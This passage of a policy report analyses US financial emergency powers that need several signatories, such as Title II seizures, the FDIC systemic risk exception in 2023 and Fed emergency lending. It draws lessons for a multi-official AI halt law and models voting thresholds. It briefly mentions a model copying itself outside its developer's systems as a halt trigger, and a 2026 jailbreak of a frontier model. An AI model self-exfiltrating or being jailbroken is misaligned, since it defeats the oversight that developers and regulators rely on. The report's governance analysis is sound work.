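Once the Secretary has made the determination, the FDIC becomes receiver without a court hearing if the firm's directors consent. The directors have some reason to consent, because Title II protects them from lawsuits by shareholders and creditors if they do so in good faith. If they refuse, section 5382 requires the Secretary to petition the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

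The judge may examine only two of the seven determinations: that the firm is in danger of default and that it is a financial company. The judge can reject the petition only if the Secretary's conclusion on these points was arbitrary and capricious, which is a hard standard for a firm to meet. Under the U.S. Code, a judge who rejects the petition must immediately give written reasons, and the Secretary can amend and refile it. If the judge has not ruled within 24 hours of receiving the petition, it is granted automatically and the liquidation begins.

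A seizure therefore needs the active approval of the boards and the Secretary, but it goes ahead if the judge does not rule. Letting it proceed without a ruling makes sense if the main danger at that stage is delay. Three bodies have already agreed by then, and the firm's creditors could start a run if they heard about the case.

The original Senate bill gave the firm a somewhat better chance. Three bankruptcy judges from Delaware would have heard the case within 24 hours and asked whether substantial evidence supported the Secretary, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *The Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010). In May 2010, a compromise amendment by Senators Shelby and Dodd, the committee's senior Republican and its Democratic chairman, moved the case to Washington, adopted the looser standard and added the automatic approval. It also limited a receivership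 to three years, with two possible one-year extensions, according to Credit Slips' *Resolution Authority* (2010). The second extension needs the Treasury Secretary's agreement.

The law professor Thomas Merrill (2013) told a House committee that these rules effectively required judges to "rubber stamp" the executive's decision. Merrill (2014), in *Dodd-Frank orderly liquidation authority*, also objected to the secrecy of the proceedings. Creditors get no notice, and anyone who reveals the case risks prison. He argued that this raised serious questions about due process, free speech and the proper role of federal judges. The courts have had no chance to settle these questions in a real seizure, because the government is not known to have used the power since Congress created it in 2010.

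### Why Congress chose several bodies

Congress required several approvals mainly to keep seizures rare. The Senate committee wrote that it intended the steps to make use of this power "very rare" and that most failing firms should still go through bankruptcy. It called the threshold very high and counted four hurdles: the two boards' votes, the Secretary's determination and the judges' review.

A draft bill that the House Financial Services Committee (2009) published in March 2009 already required a two-thirds vote of the Federal Reserve Board, and the Treasury Department (2009) kept the requirement in its own draft that July. The requirement probably came from banking law, where Congress had created a very similar three-body rule in 1991.

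An earlier rule, the systemic risk exception (12 U.S.C. § 1823(c)(4)(G)), restrains bank rescues. In the 1980s, regulators often let troubled banks stay open, and many ran up larger losses before they closed. Congress responded by ordering the FDIC to resolve each failed bank in the way that cost its insurance fund least, which usually leaves deposits above the insurance limit, now $250,000, exposed to losses. Under the exception, the FDIC can spend more if two-thirds of its own board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve Board recommend it. The Treasury Secretary must then determine, after consulting the President, that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability and that the FDIC's help would avoid or reduce the harm.

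The exception requires almost the same signatories and votes as Title II, so it is the best available evidence of how quickly such bodies can agree. However, it has no court step, and it usually gives people money instead of taking a business away from them.

### Six uses of the bank exception

The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) lists six uses of the exception, the first five during the 2008–2009 financial crisis.

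| Case | What the exception was to allow | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Wachovia | A partial guarantee of $312 billion of assets, to help Citigroup buy the bank | Wells Fargo bought it without FDIC help |
| Citigroup | A partial guarantee of $306 billion of its assets | The guarantee never paid out, and the government received stock and warrants |
| Bank of America | A partial guarantee of $118 billion of assets | The bank paid a fee to cancel it before it was final |
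| Temporary Liquidity Guarantee Program | Guarantees for new bank debt and for large business accounts | The debt guarantees made money and the account guarantees lost it |
| Legacy Loan Program | Partial guarantees for old loans bought under a Treasury programme | It never went beyond a pilot |
| Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, 2023 | Protection for all deposits | The FDIC projects a cost of $16.7 billion |

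None of the first five cases involved a bank in receivership. Officials even used the exception for programmes open to all banks, including healthy ones, although Congress had clearly meant it for dealing with failed banks. All three bodies agreed each time, as the law required. This requirement may well have stopped one agency from stretching the law alone, but it could not prevent abuse when all three agreed. Congress ended the practice in 2010 by limiting the exception to banks in receivership.

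### The weekend of 10 to 12 March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had about $209 billion in assets and mainly served technology start-ups and their investors. About 88% of its deposits were uninsured. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, it announced a $1.8 billion loss on securities it had sold to cover withdrawals, and depositors took their money out even faster. In April 2023, GAO published a detailed timeline of what followed.

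On Thursday evening, as SVB was failing, the heads of the Treasury, the FDIC and the Federal Reserve began to discuss informally whether the damage might spread. California's bank regulator closed SVB at 11:15 on Friday morning and appointed the FDIC as receiver, a step that did not require the three bodies to agree. That afternoon the Federal Reserve told the FDIC that Signature Bank, a New York bank with $110 billion in assets, was overdrawn.

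FDIC and Federal Reserve staff started work on the systemic risk exception on Saturday and were still exchanging drafts on Sunday. The Federal Reserve Board met at 1:30 p.m. that day, partly by video and telephone, under expedited procedures (Federal Reserve, *Closed Board Meeting on March 12, 2023*, 2023), and voted unanimously for the exception. The FDIC's board met just after 5 p.m. and did the same. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen approved the exception for both banks at 5:56 p.m., and the three agencies announced it at 6:15. New York's regulator also closed Signature that day.

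Yellen signed her approval about 54 hours after SVB's closure, less than four and a half hours after the Federal Reserve's meeting began, and 39 minutes after the FDIC's meeting ended.

The transcript of that meeting, the FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023), covers only 14 minutes. Staff presented the cases and no director asked a question about them, though two of the five, Travis Hill and Jonathan McKernan, were at their first board meeting. The chairman, Martin Gruenberg, said all the directors had been able to review the papers beforehand. In *Systemic Risk Exception Recommendation* (2023), the FDIC official Ryan Tetrick had already told them that the Federal Reserve expected to make a comparable recommendation and that the Secretary expected to approve it.

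The votes therefore seem to have confirmed an agreement that already existed. Requiring them can still be useful, because officials who know they need another body's vote have to deal with its objections while drafting. GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025) found that FDIC lawyers sent their materials to senior staff at the Treasury and two other agencies before the meeting and revised them as appropriate. The transcript doesn't show whether anybody raised a serious doubt during that review.

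The FDIC's directors also voted on First Republic, a San Francisco bank with $212 billion in assets that had lost about $25 billion of deposits on Friday but had not failed. According to the FDIC's *Minutes of the March 12, 2023 Special Meeting of the Board* (2023), the resolution covered all three banks, but the chairman could send the recommendation only for banks going into receivership. First Republic stayed open that weekend, and Yellen's determinations did not include it. The directors required another two-thirds vote before the FDIC could carry out a transaction involving any of the banks.

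Both ideas could be useful in an AI law. Signatories could approve a halt in advance that would take effect only if a specified event occurred, such as a model copying itself outside its developer's systems. They could also approve an immediate halt but keep a vote on what happens next.

### Preparation, cost and GAO's findings

Rehearsed plans contributed little to this speed. SVB had sent the FDIC its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and staff were still reviewing it when the bank failed. They had tentatively judged that it was not thorough, partly because it did not name possible buyers. Signature's first plan was not due until June 2023. Banking Dive reported that the FDIC's inspector general later found the agency's readiness for large regional bank failures "not sufficiently mature".

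Current data and existing relationships mattered more. During the weekend, the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and a third bank regulator collected real-time figures on withdrawals and available cash from the banks they supervised. FDIC examiners were in frequent contact with the banks most at risk. This information allowed the two boards' staffs to give six grounds for the exception, including further deposit outflows, tighter credit and companies being unable to pay their workers.

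The same supervisors had been much slower before the crisis. GAO found that the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco had recommended no enforcement actions against SVB, despite serious problems with SVB's management and its access to cash. Staff began drafting a memorandum of understanding with SVB in August 2022 and had not finished it when the bank failed. The FDIC lowered Signature's overall rating only the day before that bank closed. These delays arose within single agencies, not from a need for three bodies to agree, so a law that required only one signatory could suffer from them just as badly.

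To cover the projected $16.7 billion loss, the FDIC charged a special fee to 110 banks that each had over $5 billion in uninsured deposits. GAO concluded in 2025 that protecting the depositors had probably helped prevent further instability. Withdrawals from smaller banks slowed within a week and stabilised the following week. But GAO could not separate the effect of the protection from that of an emergency lending programme the Federal Reserve announced the same evening. It also warned that banks and large depositors might take more risks if they expected the same protection again.

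The Congressional Research Service was more sceptical, noting that officials with such broad powers may have "itchy trigger fingers" and that other banks might have survived the withdrawals without help. Although eleven board members and a Secretary all agreed to the intervention, it is still uncertain whether it was necessary. Congress has since tightened the reviews that follow. Under a law that the Service described in July 2026, a failed bank's regulator must report to Congress on its own supervision, and GAO's review has a wider scope.

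### What one weekend proves about speed

In March 2023, three bodies reached agreement within a weekend and completed the formal approvals in one afternoon. A rule of this kind therefore does not have to take weeks.

The speed of this decision does not prove that the three bodies would act as quickly if one of them had doubts. Both votes were unanimous, and each body expected the others to agree before the FDIC's directors met. If two of those directors had wanted another day of analysis, the exception would have had to wait, and the law set no deadline for their vote. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve sometimes disagree, as they did over the living wills, and a split on 12 March would have left uninsured depositors without the guarantee on Monday morning.

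The officials were also lucky that the 54 hours fell on a weekend. Stock markets were closed and most banks would not reopen for ordinary business until Monday, which eased the pressure, although Treasury staff still heard of runs at other banks. First Republic lost $25 billion on one weekday, which suggests that the same 54 hours might have done much more damage midweek. The authorities took only one formal step during business hours that week, closing SVB, and it did not require three-body agreement.

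The Secretary must document a decision to use the exception and notify Congress, but the law creates no similar duty when a board declines to recommend it. The six known cases are therefore all ones in which the bodies agreed, and they cannot show how often one body delayed or prevented a rescue that the others wanted. The record is consistent with the view that three bodies agree quickly only when all of them want to act and markets are closed, but it does not prove it. A legislator should treat the 2023 weekend as close to the best case.

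### What carries over to an AI halt

The voting procedure would be easy to copy, but the conditions that made it fast would be harder to reproduce. Officials can vote by video, exchange drafts before they meet and approve an order conditionally, whether the order concerns a bank or an AI model.

The bank agencies had supervised SVB and Signature for years and had legal access to their records. In June 2026, by contrast, White House officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak from the chief executive of another company. If a law required three signatures but gave the signatories no inspectors of their own, each might need days to understand the evidence, or might trust the agency that brought it. The FRONTIER Act's private assessors could provide some of the knowledge the signatories need, as long as their reports went to every signatory and not only to the Commerce Secretary.

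Sharing data might also resolve fewer disagreements about AI than about banks. Bank regulators broadly agree on how to measure withdrawals and cash, and on why a bank that runs out of cash is in trouble. The government and Anthropic disagreed about what the jailbreak showed even though both knew what Amazon's researchers had done. Three agencies could likewise have the same test results and disagree about whether a model was dangerous. They could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance on which results would justify a halt, though they could not foresee every danger.

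Plans seem less essential, since the FDIC managed in 2023 with a poor plan for one bank and none for the other. But it had long experience of closing banks and a standard method, which is to set up a temporary "bridge bank" that takes over the deposits and keeps operating. No agency has comparable experience of stopping a training run or a developer's internal use of a model. The emergency exercises in the British amendment would help, especially if both the operators and the officials who must sign off on a halt took part.

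The biggest difference between the 2023 rescue and an AI halt is what the affected companies want. In 2023 Treasury staff spoke to asset managers, venture capital representatives and banks similar to SVB, many of which stood to gain from a rescue. The banks that paid for it were billed later. An AI halt would immediately cost a developer money, and the developer would probably resist. It could focus its lobbying on the official most hesitant to sign. The closest legal parallel is a Title II seizure over the objections of a firm's directors, which has never happened. The good evidence on how quickly officials can agree comes from a rescue, which resembles an AI halt much less.

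Title II's high threshold may also be more than a short AI halt needs. Liquidation by the FDIC is permanent, whereas a developer could resume work after a 45-day provisional order, as Anthropic did after 18 days. The 24-hour court rule might be worth copying even for a short halt, since the FRONTIER Act would keep ordinary challenges out of court until a final order. Giving a judge one day to rule, with the halt remaining in force if the judge did not, would add little delay and could stop the most obviously unfounded orders. This would be a real check only if the judge could examine whether the model was dangerous, and not just whether it met the legal definition of a frontier model.

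## The Treasury's veto over emergency Federal Reserve lending

Emergency lending by the Federal Reserve needs the agreement of one board and the Treasury Secretary, while a Title II seizure needs two boards and the Secretary. Officials have used this lending power several times since Congress began requiring the Secretary's approval in 2010, and in November 2020 the Fed and the Treasury disagreed publicly.

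The Federal Reserve ordinarily lends to banks. Since 1932, Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act has also let it lend to other firms in an emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Reserve* (2020) reports 123 such loans by 1936, totaling only $1.5 million. The Federal Reserve then lent nothing to non-banks under the section until 2008.

### Five governors and, since 2010, a Secretary

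Before 2010, the Federal Reserve could make an emergency loan without the agreement of anyone outside the central bank. At least five governors on its seven-seat Board had to vote for the loan and find that circumstances were "unusual and exigent". The borrower had to be unable to get adequate credit from banks, and the loan had to be secured.

The Board used this freedom heavily in the financial crisis. Lending under section 13(3) peaked at $710 billion in November 2008 and included rescues of the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. Borrowers repaid everything with interest, and the Federal Reserve made over $30 billion. Federal Reserve History's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers* nevertheless describes the rescues as politically unpopular and says Congress changed the law for that reason.

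The Dodd-Frank Act tried to stop rescues of single failing firms while keeping the power to support whole markets. Emergency loans must now go through a programme open to many borrowers, and insolvent firms cannot take part. Title II was meant to deal with firms the Federal Reserve could no longer save. Under the current text, published by the Federal Reserve, the Board also "may not establish any program or facility" without the Treasury Secretary's prior approval.

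The Treasury itself had asked for this veto. Its July 2009 draft, *Additional Improvements for Financial Crisis Management*, would have added the Secretary's "prior written approval" to the five Board votes already needed for any emergency lending. Congress dropped the word "written" and required approval for creating a programme instead. It set no test or deadline for the Secretary's decision and did not require reasons for a refusal. By contrast, the Secretary must make seven determinations before seizing a firm under Title II.

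The veto would probably not have stopped the loans that angered Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury Secretary supported everything the Board did under section 13(3) in 2008. The Federal Reserve's *Record of Policy Actions of the Board of Governors* notes the Treasury's support for the AIG loan. The ban on lending to single firms restricted such rescues much more than the veto did.

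The main objection made on the Federal Reserve's behalf is that the veto weakens its independence. The central bank argues that people must trust it to set interest rates without political direction, and a Secretary who can refuse its emergency programmes has some influence over it. The Congressional Research Service accepted that the veto reduces this independence but questioned how much it affects interest-rate policy, since emergency lending is rare. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Revising the Legal Framework for Non Bank Emergency Lending* (2021) listed Treasury approval among the restrictions in a framework it proposed replacing.

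The central bank's leaders objected more strongly to later bills that would have added more signatories. One, which the House passed in November 2015, would have required the votes of nine of the twelve regional Reserve Bank presidents as well as five governors. Every federal banking regulator responsible for a borrower would also have had to certify that the borrower was solvent. Janet Yellen, then the Federal Reserve's chair, said that the bill would "essentially repeal the Federal Reserve's remaining ability to act in a crisis". Jerome Powell, then a governor, thought that the 2010 changes had struck a reasonable balance but that Congress should go no further. Both were apparently willing to accept one outside signatory.

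### When a governor cannot be reached

Five governors' votes can be hard to collect overnight. For that reason, lawyers at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York once kept an alternative loan agreement in their emergency manual, the "Doomsday Book". The New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a Yale case study of the Bear Stearns loan, found that the lawyers deleted the agreement as Congress relaxed the voting rule in the early 2000s.

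The relaxed rule is in the U.S. Code's *§ 248. Enumerated powers*, at subsection (r). If fewer than five governors are in office, all of them must agree. If some governors are in office but out of reach, the others can approve emergency lending without them on these conditions:

- at least two governors are available, and all the available governors take part and agree;
- they find that the circumstances are unusual and exigent, that the borrower cannot get adequate credit elsewhere, and that action is necessary to prevent or limit serious economic harm;
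- they find that they have tried every available means of contacting the others, and that the decision cannot wait until enough of them respond;
- the Board can demand repayment of the loan at any time.

The governors must put these findings in writing and send them as soon as practicable to their absent colleagues and to the heads of two congressional committees.

On Thursday 13 March 2008, Bear Stearns told the New York Reserve Bank that it would have to file for bankruptcy the next morning without a loan. Two Board seats were vacant, so the ordinary rule required all five serving governors to agree, but one was travelling and unavailable, as LawFuel reported. The other four approved the loan on Friday, and the Reserve Bank lent $12.9 billion against $13.8 billion of collateral before the markets opened.

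Minutes published by the Federal Reserve (2008) show that the missing governor, Frederic Mishkin, joined a Board meeting by telephone that Sunday. All five governors then approved a loan of up to $30 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns. The rule had allowed an urgent decision to be made before all five governors could take part in a fuller one. The Friday loan did little to calm investors, and Bear Stearns's shares fell by nearly 40% in the first half-hour of trading.

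The exception allows fewer governors to approve a loan but requires every available governor to agree. With seven governors present, a loan can pass over two objections, but if only four can be reached, any one of them can block it. This makes it harder to get a controversial loan through while a known opponent is unreachable, although the people who want the loan are still the ones who certify that they could not reach their colleague. Under regulations in the eCFR, the Chair alone decides whether an emergency exists under the Board's quorum rule, or the Vice Chair does if the Chair is unavailable.

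An AI law that requires three officials to sign a halt could copy the statutory exception almost word for word. Two of them could order a halt together if they recorded their attempts to reach the third, and the full group could cancel the order as soon as it met. A law that requires two signatures would need a different solution, such as naming a deputy for each official in advance, because one absence would leave a single official in charge.

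The exception covers absent governors but not the Treasury Secretary. A deputy can normally act for a Secretary who is ill or out of contact. But section 13(3) gives the Board no way to proceed if the Secretary is at work, has read the proposal and is still undecided.

### Approvals in March 2020 and March 2023

The Secretary's approval caused little visible delay when the pandemic hit financial markets. The Federal Reserve announced six programmes between 17 and 23 March 2020, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin approved each of them. The programmes supported several markets, including those for short-term company debt, corporate bonds and securities backed by consumer loans. The Treasury pledged $10 billion to each of five programmes to protect the Federal Reserve against losses.

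The Congressional Research Service noted that four of the six programs closely followed designs from 2008, so Mnuchin was approving measures whose results officials already knew. The other two, for corporate bonds, were new, so old designs cannot fully explain the speed of approval, but they must have reduced how many questions the Treasury needed to ask. Officials could reduce questions about an AI halt in the same way, by preparing model orders with most of the terms settled before any emergency.

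The Bank Term Funding Program followed on the evening of Sunday 12 March 2023, when the three bodies also announced protection for Silicon Valley Bank's depositors. It offered banks loans of up to a year against government bonds and similar assets. The Federal Reserve valued these at face value, which was often well above their market price, so a bank could raise cash for withdrawals without selling bonds at a loss. Yellen, by then Treasury Secretary, approved the programme and made up to $25 billion available to cover losses. If officials began designing it only after Silicon Valley Bank closed on Friday morning, the proposal and approval together took less than three days.

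Like the bank rescues, these approvals are weak evidence of how often a signatory would refuse. The Board has little reason to vote on a programme the Secretary has already rejected by telephone, so a refusal to start one might never become public.

### The refusal of November 2020

The disagreement that became public was over whether to continue existing programmes. On 28 July 2020 Mnuchin had approved a three-month extension for several of them, which the U.S. Department of the Treasury announced in its *Statement from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Extension of Facilities* (2020). By November nine emergency programmes were running, and most were due to expire at the end of the year.

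On 19 November Mnuchin asked to extend four of the emergency lending facilities by 90 days and declined to continue the other five. Those five bought corporate bonds, lent to cities and medium-sized businesses, and supported consumer credit, using money from the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law that Congress had passed in March. In the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities* (2020), he asked the Federal Reserve to return the unused funds so that Congress could reassign $455 billion, including $26 billion meant for direct Treasury loans that had not been lent.

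The central bank had not expected this. Its officials had said that week that the programmes should continue, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Mnuchin pulls plug on some pandemic lending programs* (2020). Minutes after the letter came out, the Board said it would prefer to keep the "full suite" of programmes, BNN Bloomberg (2020) reported. But it could not insist, and the next day Powell (2020), in *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities*, agreed to return the money and acknowledged that the CARES Act gave the Secretary sole authority over these investments.

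Mnuchin based his case on Congress's control of public money. He had helped draft the relevant part of the CARES Act and believed that Congress meant the lending to stop on 31 December. The programmes also seemed to have served their purpose. The Treasury had committed $195 billion to the five programmes, enough to support about $2 trillion of lending, but they had lent only $25 billion, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Treasury Seeks to Wind Down Emergency Credit Facilities* (2020). Mnuchin wrote that if markets deteriorated, the Federal Reserve could ask the Secretary to approve the programmes again and fund them from other sources.

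Critics disputed the legal basis for Mnuchin's decision and objected to its timing. Brookings' *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities* agreed that the Treasury could make no new commitments after December but argued that nothing forced Mnuchin to withdraw money already committed. Joe Biden had just won the presidential election, and Mnuchin would leave office in January. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, accused him of trying to hinder the next administration's response to the pandemic. Axios' *Emergency Fed lending programs to expire under Mnuchin* (2020) reported concern that the programmes would be harder to revive once they ended.

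The low lending figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an emergency programme can work without spending much. Investors may buy a company's bonds because they know the central bank would buy them in a panic. In his letter, Powell credited the emergency programmes with unlocking trillions of dollars of private lending. He was defending his own institution, but his claim describes how a safeguard of this kind is supposed to work.

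Mnuchin's decision to let the programmes lapse did no obvious damage. Labonte (2022), in *Financial Regulation*, described a strong financial boom that began after the spring of 2020 and was still going in early 2022. The programmes might still have been worth keeping as insurance. Restarting them also soon became harder, because in December Congress took back most of the money and barred the Treasury from using its own stabilisation fund to restart most of the lapsed programmes.

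Mnuchin's democratic argument is persuasive as a case for letting the Treasury Secretary decide, because lending on this scale puts public money at risk and voters can hold a President's Treasury Secretary to account more easily than they can the Board's governors. It is much less persuasive as a reason for Mnuchin to decide when he did. Voters had just chosen a different President, whose own Secretary could have made the same choice a few weeks later and would have had longer in office to answer for it.

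### A veto over starting and a veto over continuing

Section 13(3) requires the Secretary's approval to "establish" a programme and does not mention extending one. The Secretary's veto over extensions comes from a 2015 Federal Reserve regulation, under which lending through a programme stops within a year unless five governors and the Secretary agree to continue it. An AI law that required approval only to "issue" an order could also leave it unclear whether renewing the order needs approval, and a developer would probably go to court over that question.

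Besides his power to refuse renewal, Mnuchin controlled the money that protected the Federal Reserve against losses, and he could cite a date in the CARES Act. The episode is therefore imperfect evidence of what a veto over renewal can do by itself. A halt order needs no comparable fund, so an official who wanted to end one would have to rely on the legal power to refuse renewal.

A veto over extending a lending programme has different effects from a veto over starting one, even if the same official holds both. Refusing to start a programme leaves markets as they were, while refusing to extend one removes support that borrowers may have planned around. With an AI halt, a refusal at the start leaves the model running, but a refusal to renew restarts a model that officials have already found dangerous. Restarting it is right if the developer has fixed the problem. If the developer hasn't, the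 halt ends only because one signatory has changed their mind or left office.

Short terms create more of these occasions. Mnuchin had to decide in July and again in November. The FRONTIER Act's final orders last up to 90 days, so a halt of about a year would take four of them. If each needed a second official's approval, a developer that failed to persuade that official to refuse in March could try again in June. Frequent renewals also protect a company from an order that is no longer justified. A law could keep that protection by setting different rules for starting and ending a halt.

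### Who proposes an AI halt and who approves it

In emergency lending, a technical body proposes and a political official approves. An AI law could copy this by letting an independent board of specialists propose a halt, subject to the Commerce Secretary's approval. It could also let the Secretary propose and the board approve. In the table, whoever proposed the halt can lift it early, but the board and the Secretary must both agree to renew it. The Federal Reserve can likewise close a lending programme before its term ends.

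| | Board proposes, Secretary approves | Secretary proposes, board approves |
|---|---|---|
| Who can prevent a halt | Either | Either |
| Whose refusal leaves a record | The Secretary's | The board's |
| Who can lift the halt early | The board | The Secretary |
| Who can end it by refusing to renew | Either | Either |

On paper, the same halts are possible whether the board or the Secretary proposes them, because both must agree. But the proposer can block a halt by never raising it, which outsiders may not notice, while the approver has to turn down a written proposal. A legislator who mainly fears that politicians will protect a favoured company should therefore let the board propose, so that the Secretary has to refuse openly. One who mainly fears that politicians will punish a company they dislike should make the Secretary propose and bring the evidence to the board.

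The second version would have suited the events of June 2026, because the warnings about Fable 5 went to political officials. They could have sent a proposal to the board on the morning of Friday 12 June. Specialists would then have had to decide whether the jailbreak was as serious as the White House believed or as minor as Anthropic claimed. Under the first version, Lutnick could not have acted until the board proposed a halt. That would have protected Anthropic better, but it might have delayed the response to a real danger.

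Either version depends on a board that can disagree with the Secretary. The Federal Reserve could contradict Mnuchin within minutes because its governors do not work for the Treasury. The Commerce Secretary would appoint the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security, who would find it much harder to contradict the Secretary. Making this officer the second signatory would therefore add little independent judgement.

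The power to lift a halt early also matters when a company bargains with the government. If the Secretary holds it, a developer can offer concessions that have little to do with safety and resume business the next day. If the board holds it, the Secretary has to wait for the order to expire, which could happen just before a change of administration. A 90-day halt ordered on 10 October of a presidential election year would expire on 8 January, 12 days before the new President took office. An outgoing Secretary could let it lapse, and the developer could release the model before a successor had any say. A law could prevent this by extending any halt in force during the transition until 30 days after the inauguration, unless both signatories agreed to end it. A developer whose model turned out to be safe could then lose up to six more weeks of business.

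## How the number of required signatures changes wrongful and missed halts

Title II and the emergency lending rule both require every signatory to agree. A halt law could instead use a threshold rule, under which an order takes effect once a set number of signatories, such as two of three, approve it. Elementary probability shows how that number affects the risks of a wrongful halt and a missed one.

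### The threshold formula

Suppose that n officials each examine a proposed halt, and that the order takes effect if at least k of them approve. If each official approves with probability a, independently of the others, the chance of a halt is

h(k, n, a) = Σ C(n, j) × aʲ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j officials from n, and each term of the sum is the chance that exactly j of them approve. When two of three officials must approve, the sum is 3a²(1 − a), the chance of exactly two approvals, plus a³, the chance of three.

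Suppose each official independently approves a justified halt with probability a = 0.9 and an unjustified one with probability a = 0.2. Under a two-of-three rule, a justified halt goes ahead with probability 3 × 0.81 × 0.1 + 0.729 = 0.972, so officials miss 2.8% of justified halts. An unjustified halt goes ahead with probability 3 × 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.008 = 0.104.

| Rule | Justified halts missed | Unjustified halts ordered |
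|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 0.1% | 48.8% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 10.4% |
| Both of two | 19% | 4% |
| All of three | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| Four of five | 8.1% | 0.7% |

Requiring two of three officials to agree leads to fewer wrongful and missed halts than relying on one, because a mistake has no effect unless two people make it. Requiring all three nearly eliminates wrongful halts but misses more than a quarter of justified ones, since each official has a one-in-ten chance of blocking them. Four of five is better than all of three on both counts because it draws on two more opinions and can still order a halt despite one mistaken refusal, but it requires briefing five officials. These figures make large groups look more reliable than they are if the officials rely on the same evidence, because they will then tend to make the same mistakes.

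Giving one named official a veto removes much of the benefit of a large group. If the Oversight Council voted on AI halts and its ten members had these probabilities, a rule of seven votes would miss only 1.3% of justified halts. If the seven had to include the Treasury Secretary, as is required when the Council designates a firm, the figure would rise to 10.7%, mostly because the Secretary alone would refuse one justified halt in ten.

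### Weighing missed halts against wrongful ones

Choosing between these rules requires a view on how much each error costs and how often a proposed halt is justified. Let M be the cost of a missed halt, W the cost of a wrongful one, and p the probability that a proposed halt is justified. The average cost per proposal is then

p × M × (share of justified halts missed) + (1 − p) × W × (share of unjustified halts ordered).

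Suppose officials receive 100 proposals and p is 0.1, so that 10 are justified and 90 are not. Compared with all of three, a two-of-three rule prevents about 2.4 missed halts and adds about 8.6 wrongful ones. The change is worth making if one missed halt costs more than about 3.6 wrongful ones. In general, all of three is better only if

M/W < 0.395 × (1 − p)/p.

The 0.395 is the chance that exactly two of the three officials approve an unjustified halt (0.096) divided by the chance that exactly two approve a justified one (0.243). If only one proposal in a hundred is justified, the limit rises from 3.6 to 39, because a looser rule then allows many more unjustified halts for each justified one.

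People who disagree about AI risk will therefore disagree about the rule, even if they accept all the arithmetic. Suppose two legislators both think a missed halt is ten times as bad as a wrongful one. The legislator who expects one proposal in ten to be justified should choose two of three, since the ratio of 10 is above the threshold of 3.6. The one who expects one in a hundred to be justified should require all three, since 10 is below that case's threshold of 39. They could argue about procedure without noticing that they disagree about how often a halt will be needed. The controls of June 2026 would not settle the matter, because the government and Anthropic still dispute whether that halt was justified.

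Letting any one of three officials order a halt is better than requiring two only if M/W is above about 14.2 × (1 − p)/p, which is 128 when p is 0.1. A legislator who fears that an uncontrolled model could kill thousands of people might well put the ratio above that. But someone who expects one proposal in a hundred to be justified and thinks both errors are equally harmful should prefer no halt power at all to a rule requiring all three officials, because about half the orders all three signed would still be wrongful.

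### Hierarchies, polyarchies and committees

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz developed this way of comparing organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), which compares centralised decision-making (hierarchy) with decentralised decision-making (polyarchy). In a hierarchy, each level must approve a proposal in turn, from the bottom to the top, so it accepts the same proposals as an all-must-sign rule. In a polyarchy, one approval from anyone is enough, so it accepts the same proposals as an any-one rule.

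Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, added committees with any threshold between these extremes and worked out the best threshold. They studied investment projects, but the same mathematics applies if a justified halt takes the place of a good project. They combined the losses from errors and the prior probability into one number, β, which here equals (1 − p)W/(pM). A high β means that most proposals are bad or that accepting a bad one causes a large loss. A committee of n should require everyone's approval if β is at least r × qⁿ⁻¹, where q is the ratio of an official's two approval probabilities, 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and r is the ratio of the two refusal probabilities, 0.1/0.8 = 0.125. For three officials the limit is 0.125 × 4.5² = 2.53, and its inverse is the 0.395 in the rule above.

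They also found that a larger committee should require more approvals, but the number should grow more slowly than the committee. For example, if p is 0.1 and a missed halt is three times as bad as a wrongful one, the best rule requires all three approvals from a committee of three, but only four from a committee of five. A drafter who adds agencies to a bill and requires all of them to sign therefore probably makes the rule stricter than intended.

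A hierarchy also reduces the number of reviews. With the probabilities used above, three officials who consider an unjustified proposal in turn carry out 1.24 reviews on average, because the first usually rejects it. If all three start at once, they carry out three. For a justified halt, officials working in turn average 2.71 reviews, so the saving is much smaller, and they take longer to approve it than officials who start at once.

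The private assessors in the FRONTIER Act could become the bottom level of such a hierarchy if a law required their support for every proposal. If an assessor were as accurate as each official and a two-of-three vote followed, the process would miss 12.5% of justified halts and let through 2.1% of unjustified ones. Both rates fall between those for requiring two of three officials and requiring all three.

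### Condorcet's theorem and its conditions

The idea that a group can judge better than its members is much older. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces the mathematics to a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem concerns a majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. If the voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Nine voters who are each right 70% of the time reach the right majority decision about 90% of the time.

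In the example, requiring two of three officials to agree led to fewer wrongful halts and fewer missed halts than relying on one official, but only because each official approved more than half of justified halts and fewer than half of unjustified ones. If officials were so reluctant to halt that each approved only 40% of justified halts, a majority of three would approve just 35% of them, so the government would miss slightly more justified halts than if one official decided.

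The theorem's two conditions, independence and competence, are also hard to satisfy together. Dietrich (2008) argued that no single notion of probability justifies both. Averaged over many cases, officials may be right more often than not, but they will tend to err together when the evidence is misleading. One can restore independence by considering a single case and holding the shared evidence fixed, but then nobody can be sure that the officials are competent, because the evidence in that case may mislead them. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019) concluded that the claim that huge groups are infallible rests on unjustified assumptions, but that larger groups can still be said to be more reliable. The case for a law with three or five signatories needs only this more modest claim.

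### The costs of agreement and of being overruled

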